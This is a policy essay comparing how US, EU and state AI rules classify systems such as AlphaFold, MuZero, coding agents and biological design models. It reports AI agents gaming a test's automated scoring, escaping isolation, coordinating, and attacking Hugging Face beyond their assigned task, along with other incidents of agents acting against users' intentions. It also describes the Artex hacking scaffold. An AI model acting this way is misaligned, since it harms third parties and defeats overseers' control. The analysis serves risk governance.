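The United States once had a separate compute threshold for biological models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about their development plans, their security for the model's parameters and their red-teaming results for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies above either threshold didn't need permission to train or release anything. Epoch AI describes both thresholds as interim figures that the Secretary of Commerce could replace.

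The lower threshold reflected the sound idea that a specialised model can be dangerous in its own field with far less compute than a general one. Aguirre cites the same idea in support of his virology exception. The threshold was also easy to apply, since a developer only had to know the model's training compute and data.

Epoch AI examined nearly a hundred biological sequence models in early 2024 and found only one, xTrimoPGLM-100B, clearly above the US reporting threshold for training compute. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Tsinghua University and a Chinese company developed xTrimoPGLM-100B, so the US rule was unlikely to apply to them. ESM3, an American model, exceeded the threshold a few months later.

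The lower threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data, so it could miss general models that also trained on a lot of biology. Galactica, a language model for science with 120 billion parameters, trained on biological databases as well as text and used more than 10^23 operations. The threshold probably didn't apply to it because biology was a minority of its data. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. At around 300 amino acids each, that is about 2 trillion tokens. A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP might use about 10 trillion tokens, so it could train on all of those sequences and most of its data would still be something else.

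A developer could also do important work below the line. In Epoch AI's later survey, 253 of the 1,196 models were fine-tuned versions of an existing one. The most popular starting point by far was Meta's protein model ESM-2, with 58 models built on it. Its largest version used more than 10^22 FLOP but less than 10^23. Epoch AI also concludes that progress in biological models is limited more by the amount and quality of data than by compute, and that compute may be even less relevant to the abilities that matter for misuse.

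President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A month later, the Arc Institute released Evo 2, which was trained with 22 times as much compute as the order's threshold for biological models. In May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research. It covered dangerous experiments on pathogens and checks by companies that make custom DNA, but set no compute threshold for AI models.

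As of October 2026, nothing seems to have replaced the revoked order's lower compute threshold for biological models. The laws in California, New York and Illinois set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, with no lower one for biology, and Evo 2 used about 2% of that. Aguirre wanted a stronger reporting rule to replace the order, but he proposed a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Every biological model in the table would fall below it, including the kind of specialised system that worries him.

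### The EU's list of uses and the research exemption

The AI Act's list of sensitive uses includes neither protein structure prediction nor game playing, so the list does not make either system high-risk. It also has no entry for biology. A new entry alone would not fully fix this, because the Act looks at the purpose a provider intends. For example, a model that predicts how easily a virus will spread is useful for planning vaccines, and its makers would honestly state that purpose in the documentation. Using the model to make a virus spread more easily would be misuse, which falls outside the intended purpose.

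A protein model can become high-risk through a different use. A company might adapt AlphaFold to judge whether a patient's mutation causes disease and sell it to hospitals as a diagnostic test. The software could then be part of a regulated medical product, and it would be high-risk if that product also needed an outside assessment. The Act would apply because a wrong answer could harm a patient, not because of any risk from pathogens.

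Some scientific systems are outside the Act altogether. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, and their output, if they meet two conditions:

- somebody developed them specifically for scientific research and development;
- that is also the sole purpose for which they were put into service.

The exemption requires that research be a system's sole purpose. MuZero easily qualifies as a research project, but the version that compressed YouTube videos does not, because it served a commercial product. That version still wouldn't be high-risk.

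AlphaFold's original purpose was clearly scientific. The article doesn't limit the exemption to universities, and drug companies that use AlphaFold to look for new drugs are also doing research and development. The hospital test would not qualify, because diagnosing a patient isn't research. A general chatbot doesn't qualify even when a scientist uses it, because nobody developed it specifically for science.

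The exemption for scientific systems is easy to confuse with two exclusions that end when a product is released. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system before it reaches the market or goes into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The scientific exemption can last as long as science remains the system's only purpose.

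The exemption applies regardless of how dangerous a model is, so it can cover a model that predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity as well as one that classifies galaxies. This works well for most research, because the high-risk duties would seriously burden a university laboratory. But Epoch AI found that universities build the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, so the exemption may cover much of the field, including the part with the most potential for misuse.

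The European Commission seems to have considered research groups elsewhere too. After a public consultation, it raised its compute figure for general-purpose models to 10^23, partly because several of its smaller reference models came from non-commercial researchers, and it considered those models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

### What biological design models can do

AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein that someone has specified. Design models propose proteins or genomes that have never existed, so they are the better test of whether a low tier is safe.

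*Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes a well-known result for ESM3. The model generated a new version of green fluorescent protein, a glowing protein that biologists attach to other molecules to make them visible. The new protein glowed in the laboratory even though it was only 58% identical to its closest known relative, so ESM3 had done much more than make a few changes to a natural protein. However, this was one protein from a thoroughly studied family, and glowing is easy to check.

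In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo models to generate whole genomes rather than single proteins. The genomes were for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and can't infect people. They tested around 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Some outcompeted the natural virus used as the template. A mixture of the new viruses also overcame resistance in three strains of *E. coli* that the natural virus couldn't infect, which is promising for treating bacterial infections.

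This is probably the strongest public evidence that AI can design a functioning virus, but it is still a long way from designing one that could cause a pandemic. The template has one of the smallest genomes known, with about 5,400 letters, and scientists have studied it for decades. About 95% of the designs failed, and the researchers had to build and test them to learn which worked. The models' developers had also deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data, so the result doesn't show how well a model trained on those viruses would do.

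#### Safeguards

Very few developers take precautions like that one. Epoch AI's survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and is the most recent broad assessment of biological AI. It used categories adapted from a risk index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two policy research groups. The main findings on safety were:

| Practice | Share of all models |
|---|---|
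| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 2.3% |
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% |

Even these low figures overstate how common safeguards and risk assessments are among specialised models, because the survey includes frontier language models such as Claude Opus 4.6. Safeguards were present in 95% of the frontier language models, compared with 1.4% of the rest. Frontier language models also made up 60% of the models with a risk assessment, leaving only about a dozen specialised models with one, out of well over a thousand.

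Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, commissioned the survey, and a language model extracted most of the data from papers. People checked every safeguard it extracted, so few should be false, but the survey may have missed some that the papers described poorly or not at all. It also records what developers do, without testing what their models can do. A model for designing heart drugs may have no safeguards because it doesn't need any. The 3.2% figure therefore measures how little the field checks, and doesn't show that the other 96.8% are dangerous.

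Safeguards can also be weak where they exist. About 23% of the models have open weights. If the developer of such a model filters dangerous sequences out of the training data, someone with suitable data can restore the missing ability by fine-tuning. Both Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 rely on this filtering. Only 3.8% of the models are available solely through an interface that the developer controls, where the developer could refuse requests or cut off users.

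#### Laboratory skill

A virus designed on a computer can't infect anyone until someone makes it, and they also have to keep it working and test it. The bacteriophage study shows that these steps are a large part of the work, even for specialists with a good laboratory and a harmless virus. The trial in which chat models gave novices no significant help with laboratory work also suggests that this work is an obstacle, although it didn't test design models.

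History offers some support too. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and several trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo, but those attempts caused no known deaths. Intent, money and a scientific education weren't enough, though the failures had several causes, including a harmless strain of anthrax, and a modern group with better advice might avoid some of them.

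The need for laboratory skill protects mainly against amateurs, and the evidence doesn't support the idea that anyone with a laptop can now make a pandemic virus. People who can already do the laboratory work, including those in state weapons programmes, can get the most from a design model. A model whose designs worked one time in twenty could save them a lot of time. The evidence therefore supports little concern about AlphaFold and more about future design models used by experts.

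### The separate verdicts

| Scheme | AlphaFold | MuZero | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Risk Tier 1 | Risk Tier 2 | MuZero drops to Tier 1 if generality excludes retraining and autonomy excludes games; it rises to Tier 3 if a game counts as a many-step task |
| Aguirre's tiers | Risk Tier 1, with a safety case if the authorities want one | Risk Tier 2 on his list of examples, Tier 1 on his description of narrow AI | A higher tier for an expert virology system |
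| Aguirre's liability rule | Ordinary liability | Ordinary liability | Exceeding the compute limits while also being general, expert and autonomous |
| EU high-risk rules | Not high-risk, and probably exempt as research | Not high-risk, and exempt as research | Use in a regulated product, such as a diagnostic test |
| EU compute rules | Not a general-purpose model | Not a general-purpose model | Adding the ability to generate language and do a wide range of tasks |
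| California, New York and Illinois compute laws | Not covered | Not covered | A broadly trained model above 10^26 FLOP |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked in 2025 | Below the biological line | Not biological, and far below the general line | Nothing now; ESM3 and Evo 2 would both have been above the biological line |

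## Which disagreements between the schemes matter for catastrophic risk?

A disagreement between schemes matters for catastrophic risk when a system could plausibly cause a catastrophe and the laws in force put it in a low class. Only two systems in the table below clearly meet both conditions. The last column uses SB 53's harm thresholds, which are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

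The table also lists biological design models such as Evo 2, which could do more harm than AlphaFold. They probably still belong in Risk Tier 1 with AlphaFold under the Future of Life Institute's scheme, because they are expert in only one subject and don't act on their own.

| System | Autonomy: Future of Life Institute | Use: EU high-risk rules | Compute: EU | Compute: three US states | Plausible catastrophic harm and its route |
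|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier assistant, plain chat | Risk Tier 2 | Transparency duties, or high-risk under the draft guidelines | Systemic-risk model | Probably a frontier model | Yes: biological or cyber, through a skilled user |
| Frontier assistant, agent mode | Risk Tier 3 | The same, with a stronger case for high-risk | Systemic-risk model | Probably a frontier model | Yes: cyber, biological or loss of control |
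| Hiring screener | Probably Risk Tier 0 | High-risk | No duties for its own model | Not covered | None |
| Robotaxi | Probably Risk Tier 2 | High-risk, with the duties in vehicle law | No duties for a model that only drives | Not covered | Possible: cyber, if an attacker took over a fleet |
| Coding agent on an open model | Probably Risk Tier 2 | Not high-risk | General-purpose, without systemic risk | Not covered | Yes: cyber |
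| AlphaFold | Risk Tier 1 | Not high-risk | Not general-purpose | Not covered | Very little: biological |
| MuZero | Risk Tier 2 | Not high-risk | Not general-purpose | Not covered | None |
| Biological design model | Probably Risk Tier 1 | Not high-risk | Probably not general-purpose | Not covered | Yes, mainly in expert hands: biological |

### Harmless and costly disagreements

The EU classifies the hiring screener as high-risk, while the other schemes impose almost no duties on it. Both positions can be right, because the EU's rules are meant to prevent unfair rejections and the other schemes are mostly meant to prevent disasters. The disagreement doesn't matter for catastrophic risk, since reclassifying the screener under any of the schemes wouldn't change the chance of a catastrophe. For the same reason, the dispute over whether a chat assistant is high-risk mostly doesn't matter either.

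The Institute's count puts MuZero and robotaxis too high, which wastes time and money. Officials in every country where people could use MuZero would have to approve its risk estimate, leaving them less time for more dangerous systems. Expert staff are scarce outside the AI companies, which is partly why those companies still lead the management of their own risks, according to *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative.

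The harm from delaying robotaxis can be roughly estimated. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have 0.2 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles than human drivers, and they drive about 4 million miles a week. If approval of a risk estimate took ten weeks and people drove those miles instead, there would be about eight more such crashes. Caputo and colleagues think risk managers should take lost benefits like these into account, although they accept that most of AI's benefits are too diffuse to measure. A hijacked fleet is a real danger, but EU type approval already includes cybersecurity rules, so the Institute's tier would mostly repeat that work.

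The schemes' disagreement over the frontier assistant isn't dangerous either. They differ on whether its maker must formally prove it safe or only assess and report risks, but the EU's compute rules already put it in their top class, and the American ones probably do too. Whether the duties in that class are strict enough is a separate question from whether the schemes identify the right systems.

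### The coding agent and Artex

Every scheme in force imposes few or no duties on the open-model coding agent, even though AISI found that the best open models were only months behind the frontier at attacking networks. More direct evidence of the risk came from criminals and government hackers in autumn 2026. On 13 November the FBI warned about Artex, an open-source scaffold that turns a language model into a hacking agent. The user states a goal in ordinary words, and the agents do most of the remaining work.

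Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the targets included government, finance, energy and healthcare. In some cases the attackers gained privileged access to a network within three hours of choosing it. The FBI also found that Artex lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once.

Artex works with almost any model, including Claude and GPT. But on the attackers' systems that investigators analysed, Chinese models were the most common, mainly DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI says this is because they are capable and cheap, and show no visible safeguards when a user presents the job as penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses).

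These models are well below the legal thresholds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and its developer trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), DeepSeek's own paper. The usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Flash's training compute is a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 2.5% of the American states' threshold. It is between the totals for the two mid-sized Qwen3 models, although V4-Flash needs much more memory than either.

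The same calculation gives about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek's larger model, V4-Pro, which is just below the EU's threshold. Later training may have pushed the total over. By September 2026 the company had a newer Flash model with at most 16 billion active parameters, a third of V4-Pro's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that this model's base version, before fine-tuning, matches V4-Pro's on the developer's internal tests of knowledge, reasoning and code. The Flash model would need over 100 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold. Even if V4-Pro is in the top class, a developer can now get similar results from a model that is probably far below the threshold.

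Under EU law, almost nobody involved in Artex would have to assess its dangers. Penetration testing isn't on the list of sensitive uses, so the rules treat Artex like any other open-source coding agent. The Institute's Tier 2 would require official approval before deployment, but the developer of a free hacking tool probably wouldn't have applied for it. He has denied responsibility for crimes committed with Artex and removed it from GitHub, but Greig reports that copies and a commercial version are still in circulation. A rule for the maker of the underlying model has a better chance of working, provided it takes effect before the model's parameters are public.

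The cost of running the agents hasn't been much of an obstacle. Amazon found groups using Artex to steal credentials for AI services, then using the stolen access to run the search for more credentials. This weakens Toby Ord's point that people who download an open model still have to pay for the computation. It also suggests that some of the agents used hosted models, whose owners could in principle have cut off their access.

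It is less clear that Artex is a catastrophic risk. Attackers have used it against banks in South Korea and Japan, and Microsoft linked it to an attack by Chinese state-backed hackers on a company that makes software for managing other firms' computers. The reported harm is mostly theft, and none of these cases is known to have reached SB 53's amounts. Artex also makes so many attempts that it sets off alarms, though defenders may struggle to keep up with it. Around the time of the FBI's warning, a series of outages in the United States included an hours-long halt to flights nationwide. No evidence has emerged that Artex caused any of them, according to Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*

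Other reports suggest that agents can reach more sensitive targets. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. Google described what it called probably the first fully automated cyberattack, in which Russian-speaking hackers' agents found and exploited weaknesses in French websites without human help. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on Politico's reporting, lists media, entertainment and education sites among the targets. These attacks strengthen the case about open models only if the attackers used open models, and an attacker who breaks into an operator's network is still far from being able to shut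 off a city's water.

The number of such attacks seems to be growing. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database of published reports, lists 80 incidents from 2025 and 177 from 2026, up to 17 November. AI did some of the attacking itself in 13 of the 2025 incidents and 79 of the 2026 incidents. AI carried out only 25 of the 289 incidents since 2023 entirely on its own. Some of the increase may come from investigators looking harder for AI, so these figures are a poor guide to the true rate.

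There is strong evidence that the coding agent is under-classified, since attackers are already using models below the thresholds on a large scale. There is moderate evidence that such an agent could cause a catastrophe today. That would require a target where an attack would do more damage, or many more successful attacks at once, and neither seems far-fetched.

### Biological design models

Existing law leaves an even larger gap for biological design models, but there is less evidence that they are dangerous now. The Commission can't put a model in its top class if the model is too narrow to be general-purpose, and the Act doesn't cover purely scientific models at all.

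Researchers have used these models to design working viruses that infect bacteria, but most of the designs failed, and making a virus still takes laboratory skill. There seems to be no public record of an attack with an AI-designed pathogen. The case for putting these models in a higher tier depends much more on the size of the possible harm than the case for the coding agent does, because an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than most cyberattacks could.

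Caputo and colleagues propose assigning systems to tiers by expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, while even an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm might be acceptable. A 1-in-10,000 chance of ten million deaths has the same expected toll as a thousand certain deaths. By this measure, a design model could belong in a higher tier than a coding agent that is much more likely to do some damage.

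The probabilities are hard to estimate. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is well suited to numerical estimates, because attackers will break into weak systems before well-defended ones and existing reporting systems will record many of those smaller attacks. Artex fits this description. There is no comparable series of small biological attacks to learn from, so any estimate for a design model would have a very large margin of error.

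Where numbers don't work, they recommend tiers based on scenarios. The top tier would mean that a harmful scenario had fully come about, and lower tiers would mean that parts of it had. If the scenario were AI-designed pandemic viruses, the work on viruses that infect bacteria might already count as a partial appearance. This is a good way to give design models a tier before anyone is harmed, but experts would have to agree on the scenarios and on how much each step towards them matters.

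### The Hugging Face incident

The Artex agents did what their users wanted, but in July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. They were taking a test of hacking ability, each supposedly isolated from the others, when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were originally trying to get round the test's automatic scoring. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work, and one issued about 10% of all assignments during the periods when it was active.

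OpenAI published its own account of the Hugging Face incident, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides an outside one. The investigators were two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI and found that the agents had worked together on goals that none could have achieved alone.

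The attack was possible because hundreds of agents took many steps over several days without a person approving each one. Classifying AI systems by intended use or training compute misses this hazard. OpenAI intended the agents for a test of their abilities, which isn't a sensitive use under the EU's list. Training the models would have taken the same compute if they had only answered questions in a chat window.

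The incident also shows why a system's autonomy setting still matters. Capability is the safer basis for assigning a tier, but the autonomy setting strongly affects how likely harm is on a given day. A regulator could assign the tier by capability and then require the developer to limit how many of its agents run without supervision and for how long.

Anthropic found a similar gap in the way security experts classify attacks. It matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and every observation fitted a category. But the catalogue has no entry for an AI that directs a whole attack or changes its plan without human help, and this behaviour distinguished the most dangerous attackers.

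The Future of Life Institute's scheme measures autonomy, but it classifies each system separately. It would probably put a single OpenAI agent in Tier 3, and 1,200 cooperating agents would also be in Tier 3. The Institute warns that AI could be more dangerous than any individual human partly because it can be copied, yet the number of copies affects the tier only if regulators add up the copies' computation and the total exceeds the Tier 4 speed limit.

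The frontier models involved, however, were almost certainly above the EU's training-compute threshold and probably above California's. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, whose refusals of hacking requests had been reduced for the test.

Most other evidence of agents escaping control also comes from the largest developers. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied their most capable internal models for that study. California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI lost control of its agents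 more than 80 times in testing (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026).

The incident shows that frontier models in the same compute class can pose very different dangers depending on how independently they act. California comes closest to accounting for this, because large developers there must report on catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The incident doesn't show that the compute laws overlook a dangerous system, and it adds little to the case about mid-sized open models. METR studied the most capable models, so the lack of similar reports about smaller ones is only weak evidence that they are safe.

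### Three ways of combining the schemes

A legislature doesn't have to choose just one measure. It could give each system the highest class it receives under any scheme, use compute to decide which models need capability tests, or keep a separate list of dangerous domains. The results for the systems compared here would be roughly these:

| System | Highest tier under any scheme | Compute filter at 10^25 FLOP, then tests | List of dangerous domains |
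|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier assistant | High | Tests decide | Depends on how the list treats general models |
| Hiring screener | High | Low | Low |
| Robotaxi | High | Low | Low |
| Coding agent | High only if an autonomy-graded scheme is in force | Low | Depends on how the list defines hacking |
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | Low, unless the list covers all of biology |
| MuZero | High if an autonomy-graded scheme is in force | Low | Low |
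| Biological design model | Low | Low | High if it falls within the list |

#### The highest tier under any scheme

Taking the highest tier would correct the coding agent's class only if a legislature enacted something like the Institute's proposal, because the use and compute rules both put the agent in a low class. It would not raise the biological design model's class, because even the Institute's count leaves that model in Tier 1 unless regulators adopt Aguirre's exception for virology.

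This rule would also keep every over-classification. MuZero, for example, would be in a high tier because one scheme defines generality oddly, and each added scheme would introduce its own mistakes.

Another difficulty is that the classes address different harms. If the screener's high-risk status put it in a shared top tier, its vendor might have to estimate the risk of major harm from ranking CVs. It would make more sense to apply the duties of every class a system belongs to, as the EU already does with its separate rules for models and systems.

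#### Compute first, then capability tests

Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds assumed that a closer examination would follow. Caputo and colleagues describe how one could work over a model's whole life:

- Before training, the developer forecasts the model's abilities from the planned compute, data and architecture. The forecast gives the model a provisional tier, and some duties start immediately, such as protecting the parameters from theft.
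- During the main training run, evaluators test the model at several checkpoints to see whether it is exceeding the forecast.
- After that run, and again after fine-tuning, they test it for dangerous abilities. If safeguards can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the developer doesn't release the model.
- After release, they reassess it when a better scaffold, a new way round its safeguards or a newly skilled group of attackers changes the danger.

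For models above the filter, this corrects classifications that are too high or too low. A mediocre model that used a lot of compute could move to a lower category after testing. Agent mode could now affect the classification, because evaluators could test the model in a scaffold or run many copies together. The screener, the robotaxi and MuZero would stay out of the process, which is reasonable as long as employment and vehicle law cover the first two.

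Using compute as a filter for testing changes nothing for models below it. With a filter at 10^25 FLOP, no one would have to test V4-Flash, Evo 2 or either Qwen3 model. A filter at 10^24 would catch V4-Flash, Evo 2 and the dense Qwen3 model, but not the sparse one, whose fine-tuned version came close to Gemini 3 Pro at fixing code. A filter at 10^23 would catch the sparse model too, along with most language models above about a billion parameters and AlphaGo Zero, which only plays Go. Testing all of those would burden many of the small developers that thresholds are meant to spare.

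Caputo and colleagues suggest reducing the work of reassessing older models by grouping those trained with similar compute and data, then testing one representative of each group. The same approach could reduce the testing that a low compute filter would require. However, they aren't sure that similar models respond alike to new techniques, and fine-tuning could make two copies of the same model very different.

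The tests will also miss some abilities. The memo treats a capability test as a lower bound, since a better scaffold might get more out of the same model. It therefore recommends a safety buffer that puts systems near a boundary into the higher tier. The buffer would be larger for less accurate measurements and more severe tiers. This would reduce under-classification but cause some over-classification. The memo also warns that forecasts based on compute and data are less reliable for specialised biological models and for models that reason at length before they answer.

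Evaluators may discover a new danger in an open-weight model only after its release, when the developer can no longer add safeguards or withdraw the model. Caputo and colleagues accept that an extremely capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever safeguards it has, if attackers can remove them.

#### A list of dangerous domains

A domain list would cover a model because of its subject, regardless of compute. Executive Order 14110 came close to this with its lower reporting threshold for biological models, but that threshold was still based on compute. Of the three combinations, only a domain list would reliably cover a small biological design model.

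A list that included all of biology could cover a great deal of harmless research, since it would apply to AlphaFold and more than a thousand other models, most of them from universities. A narrower entry that covered only models trained on data about viruses that infect humans would exclude Evo 2, because its developers left those viruses out of the training data. If someone fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing data, their version would be on the list, but a regulator might never hear about it.

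Domain lists work much less well for hacking. A model that learns to repair software also learns a lot about software's weaknesses, so no distinct kind of training data marks a model as dangerous. A list of every model that might be good at hacking would include almost every coding model. Limiting the list to models intended for hacking would let a developer avoid it by describing the product as a general programming assistant.

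Capability tests therefore suit hacking, and a domain list suits biology. A law that used both, with a compute filter low enough to include models like V4-Flash, would remove more of the dangerous errors than any single scheme in the table. It would still miss some capable sparse models and depend on tests of the model alone, run before anyone knew which scaffolds people would connect to it.

### The case against fixed categories

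All these combinations put a system in a class and leave it there until somebody reclassifies it. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed categories are increasingly inadequate on their own, because a system can become riskier without crossing any formal boundary. The same language model might summarise articles for one customer and advise doctors for another. A recommendation algorithm can change gradually as its data changes. In credit scoring, human reviewers have come to defer to software meant only to support their decisions. Fixed categories can also be too strict, forcing a useful system into a class that doesn't suit it.

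Engin and Hand would track every system along three dimensions:

- decision authority, meaning how far the person or the machine actually makes the decision;
- process autonomy, meaning how far the system runs without human intervention;
- accountability, meaning how responsibility is divided when something goes wrong.

Regulators would then define categories as ranges on these dimensions, as doctors define obesity as a body mass index of 30 or more. They could move the boundaries when circumstances changed. A hospital, for example, could record how often its doctors override a diagnostic system. If they almost never do, the system has more authority than its official role as an adviser suggests. The same measure would help with software that screens job applicants, by distinguishing a recruiter who reviews every file from one who always accepts the software's ranking.

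The Hugging Face incident closely fits one proposed boundary, the point at which separate agents begin to behave as a group and oversight has to cover the whole network. A developer could monitor for communication between supposedly isolated agents, which would be a simple warning that they had reached this point.

Engin and Hand would keep the EU's risk tiers as a baseline and adjust oversight within them. They warn that moving boundaries too often would confuse companies and be an overreaction to minor changes. They admit that there is no standard way to measure a system's position on the three dimensions, so "strong autonomy" would be about as hard to identify as under the Institute's scheme.

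Continuous tracking also needs an organisation that can watch the system and is willing to report what it finds. A hospital, a robotaxi company or OpenAI could do this, but a criminal who runs Artex on a private server won't, and neither will most people who download a biological model. For open-weight systems, a regulator can count on someone to measure the danger only before the developer publishes the parameters.
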